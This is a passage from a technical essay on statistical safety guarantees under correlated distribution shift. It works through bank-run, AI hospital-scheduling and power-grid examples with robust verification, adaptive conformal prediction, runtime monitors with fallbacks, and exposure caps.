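The risk also accumulates over time. If a model is wrong with probability at most 0.1 percent each day, the bound (1 − ε)^n from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees only about a 69 percent chance (0.999^365) that a verified property holds for a full year. The bound requires the 0.1 percent limit to hold each day given that the model has been right so far. If each error lasts 30 days, the same daily rate leaves nearly 99 percent of years free of errors.

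### What a record without failures can establish

Decades of experience can give a regulator only a loose upper limit on how often assumptions fail. If the yearly probability of failure were 9.5 percent, 30 independent years would still pass without a failure 5 percent of the time. After 30 such years, a regulator can therefore conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly probability is below about 10 percent. Lowering this limit to 2 percent would take 149 years without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take almost 3,000.

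*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses the general formula, in which the probability of safety after k failures in N independent trials follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. One failure in 30 years would raise the limit from 9.5 to about 15 percent. The formula suits robots, which engineers can run thousands of times under the conditions they will meet in use. A simulator can produce 3,000 years of bank withdrawals overnight, but the bound would apply only to the simulated depositors.

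Real years are seldom independent. If each decade has its own economic conditions, and those conditions determine whether a failure occurs, 30 years provide only three independent observations. Three decades without a failure show only that the probability of a failure in the next decade is below 63 percent. The figure of one failure in 50 years will therefore usually rest partly on judgment, and anyone who uses it in a guarantee should say so.

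### Assumptions that someone could find false

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. More than half of the assumptions it classifies concern modeling, and explicit assumptions about human behavior are rare. They are probably less rare in the wider literature, because the survey leaves out research on how people interact with such systems.

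Li and colleagues excluded assumptions that no observation could contradict, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". By that standard, a bank cannot assume that its depositors behave normally, but it could assume that the variance of daily withdrawals is at most 1.5 times what it would be if depositors acted independently, and check this every month. Passing the check would be weak evidence against a run next week, but if the check failed, the bank would know that its guarantee no longer applies.

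### Verifying over a set of dependence structures

A verifier can also use distributionally robust verification, which proves that the specification holds for the worst joint distribution in a set. The verifier then does not have to assume one form of dependence.

The bank with 10,000 depositors shows how much spare cash a wider set requires. Each depositor has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing today, and the bank fails if at least 500 do. If any two depositors have correlation at most ρ, the variance v of the number of withdrawals is at most 99(1 + 9,999ρ), and by a standard inequality the probability of failure is at most v/(v + 400²). The last column gives the cash the bank would need to keep its daily probability of failure below 0.1 percent.

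| Assumption about dependence | Bound on failure today | Cash needed, share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 1 in 10^14 | 1.3% |
| Any two depositors uncorrelated | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| Correlation at most 0.001 | 0.7% | 11% |
| Correlation at most 0.01 | 5.9% | 33% |
| None | 20% | 100% |

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) covers the case where any two people act independently of each other but larger groups may not. For this bank, no longer assuming independence among groups of three or more raises the bound from 1 in 10^14 to 0.06 percent. Data on pairs of customers cannot justify the lower bound, because they don't show whether larger groups act independently.

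Someone still has to choose the set. Instead of relying on that choice, the bank could publish the value of ρ at which its guarantee fails. With cash for 500 withdrawals, it meets the 0.1 percent limit only if ρ is below about 0.00006. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems where several decision-makers act at once. It computes upper and lower bounds for different amounts of uncertainty, which become more conservative as the uncertainty grows.

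Robust methods protect against some wrong assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Geometric Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) tested solutions under five possible true distributions. The ordinary solutions violated their constraints in 4 to 23 scenarios, depending on the case, and the robust ones in at most two. But this protection covers only the distributions in the set the method assumes. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) covers all distributions with a given mean and covariance, without assuming a particular shape for the tails. A correlated shift changes the covariance, so it can take the true distribution outside that set. If the bank estimates the covariance from ten years without a mass withdrawal, every distribution in the set may be too optimistic.

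### Prediction intervals that adapt

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors. If 90 percent of a hospital's past forecasts were within 40 patients of the actual count, tomorrow's interval is the forecast plus or minus 40. Intervals built this way will contain the actual count about 90 percent of the time if past and future days are exchangeable, which they are not after a correlated shift.

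Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after every observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, αₜ is the rate the method currently aims for, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès set α at 0.1 and the step size γ at 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. They used the method to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 crisis, intervals without the correction failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90 percent. But they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so a full week of misses would barely change the measured rate.

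The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. After T days, the miss rate differs from the target α by at most 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. This bound is about 50 percentage points after one year and 5 after ten. Even perfect long-run coverage does not ensure a correct interval on any particular day. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90 percent coverage by giving an unlimited interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth. A hospital whose intervals are correct on 99 percent of days could still be wrong on the three or four days a year when influenza peaks.

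The method may also react too slowly. Starting from an αₜ of 0.1, it can miss 23 days in a row before the interval becomes unlimited, whereas the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days. A hundred days without a miss would raise αₜ to 0.15, so the intervals would be narrower when a crisis began. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts the 23 days to three, but the intervals then vary widely in ordinary times.

Better algorithms cannot remove this conflict entirely. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) explain that coverage at each moment requires assumptions about the data, and prove that controlling the long-run rate too tightly makes daily coverage worse. Even a perfectly calibrated 90 percent interval has lucky and unlucky runs, and over 400 days its miss rate is typically about 1.5 points away from 10 percent. To stay much closer to 10 percent, a method has to widen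 its intervals after unlucky runs and narrow them after lucky ones, even though the process generating the data has not changed.

Later versions adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods without knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past predictions as new data arrive, but its coverage guarantee still holds only in the long-run limit.

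Fresh data help more if an operator can get them before acting. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) examines software that decides which possible equipment failures a grid operator can safely leave unchecked. Under certificates based on historical data, risk exceeded the 15 percent limit on two of three test grids. The paper proposes auditing a sample of current cases. This works because engineers can simulate the loss of a power line before it happens, whereas a bank cannot sample future withdrawals.

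### Monitoring with a safe fallback

The Simplex architecture is a standard engineering design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. The unverified controller runs the system until the system nears the edge of its safe range, and then a simpler, verified backup controller takes over. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have used the design in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup does not have to do everything the main controller does, as long as it can maintain or restore safety.

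This design could let a company retrain its AI without repeating the whole safety argument, since the argument covers the monitor and the backup. But the draft *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) claims that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions this requires. The alarm also should not rely on the AI's own confidence, because, as *GURU* points out, uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift.

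An alarm prevents harm only if

detection time + response time < time from the first sign to the harm.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) states a similar condition for robots, that restrictions must take effect while recovery is still feasible. There was about half an hour's warning before the 2006 crush near Mecca, but most of the demand that Virginia's grid lost in 2024 disappeared within 16 seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene.

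If the assumptions fail once in 50 years and the alarm and fallback work in time in 90 percent of those cases, the first term of the two-part bound falls from 2 to 0.2 percent. But the 90 percent is hard to justify because there are so few real shifts to test against. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes a robot monitor with a proven limit on false alarms during successful runs but no guarantee that it will detect failures. If there were a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each day, staff would see about 180 false alarms for every real failure and might start to ignore them.

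The fallback can itself cause a correlated shift if many systems use it at once. The Virginia data centers switched to backup power to protect themselves, and together they disturbed the grid.

### An AI that schedules hospital capacity

Suppose an AI books planned operations for a hospital with 500 beds. Normally, 50 emergency patients arrive each day and stay five days. Planned patients stay three days, and the AI may admit up to 40 a day, so they fill at most 120 beds and leave at least 380 for emergencies. The specification is that every emergency patient gets a bed.

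The guarantee assumes that the average rate of emergency arrivals never exceeds 60 a day, that patients arrive independently at any given rate, and that they stay no longer than five days. At 60 a day, emergencies fill 300 beds on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. The chance that they need more than 380 beds is about 1 in 250,000 on any day and less than 0.2 percent over a year.

The alarm sounds when 150 or more emergency patients arrive within two days. At the normal rate, the chance of this is about two in a million. The fallback, which works without the AI, is a fixed rule that stops all planned admissions until a manager lifts it.

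Now suppose a respiratory virus raises emergency arrivals to 90 a day. The alarm has a 99 percent chance of sounding by the end of the second day. The table shows the average number of patients.

| Day | Emergency patients | All patients, no fallback | All patients, fallback from day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 410 | 410 |
| 2 | 330 | 450 | 450 |
| 3 | 370 | 490 | 450 |
| 4 | 410 | 530 | 450 |
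| 5 | 450 | 570 | 450 |

Without the fallback, the hospital runs out of beds on day 4. Staff could delay the cancellations by at most one day. Even if they act on time, random variation leaves about a 1 percent chance of running out on each day that the wave continues at full strength, so the fallback gives a weaker guarantee than the original.

The fallback fails if the shift is faster. If 150 emergency patients arrived on each of two successive days, the alarm would sound after the first day, but the hospital would need 530 beds by the end of the second. Sending patients to neighboring hospitals would help after a local accident, but probably not in an epidemic that has filled those hospitals too.

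The alarm can also miss a slow change. If the AI keeps postponing some surgeons' patients, those surgeons might start sending them through the emergency department. This could raise emergency arrivals to 65 a day, above the assumed limit, for weeks without triggering the two-day alarm. A monthly average would probably show the increase. The hospital also has to monitor length of stay, because a disease that kept patients in bed for eight days would fill 400 beds with no increase in arrivals.

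### Limiting exposure

The hospital can cancel operations, but it cannot limit how many people fall ill. Some operators can limit the total, as when a venue limits how many people enter or a bank caps daily withdrawals. Such a cap gives a worst-case bound if the system can tolerate the largest total the cap allows.

Suppose a power grid can absorb a sudden change of 1,500 megawatts, and several companies use AI to control electric car chargers. If each company can switch at most 300 megawatts, five companies could all act in the same second without causing a blackout. With ten companies, the limit for each would have to fall to 150 megawatts, because the safe limit for one controller depends on how many others could act at the same time. Somebody must therefore add up the load that could switch at once across all the companies, as well as data centers and other equipment that might respond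 to the same event.

With caps, the companies may have to charge cars more slowly even when nothing goes wrong. But the guarantee then depends on whether the cap works, which is much easier to test than how a population will behave in a crisis. If a switch works in all of 3,000 independent tests under realistic conditions, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that its chance of failing on a given use is below 0.1 percent.
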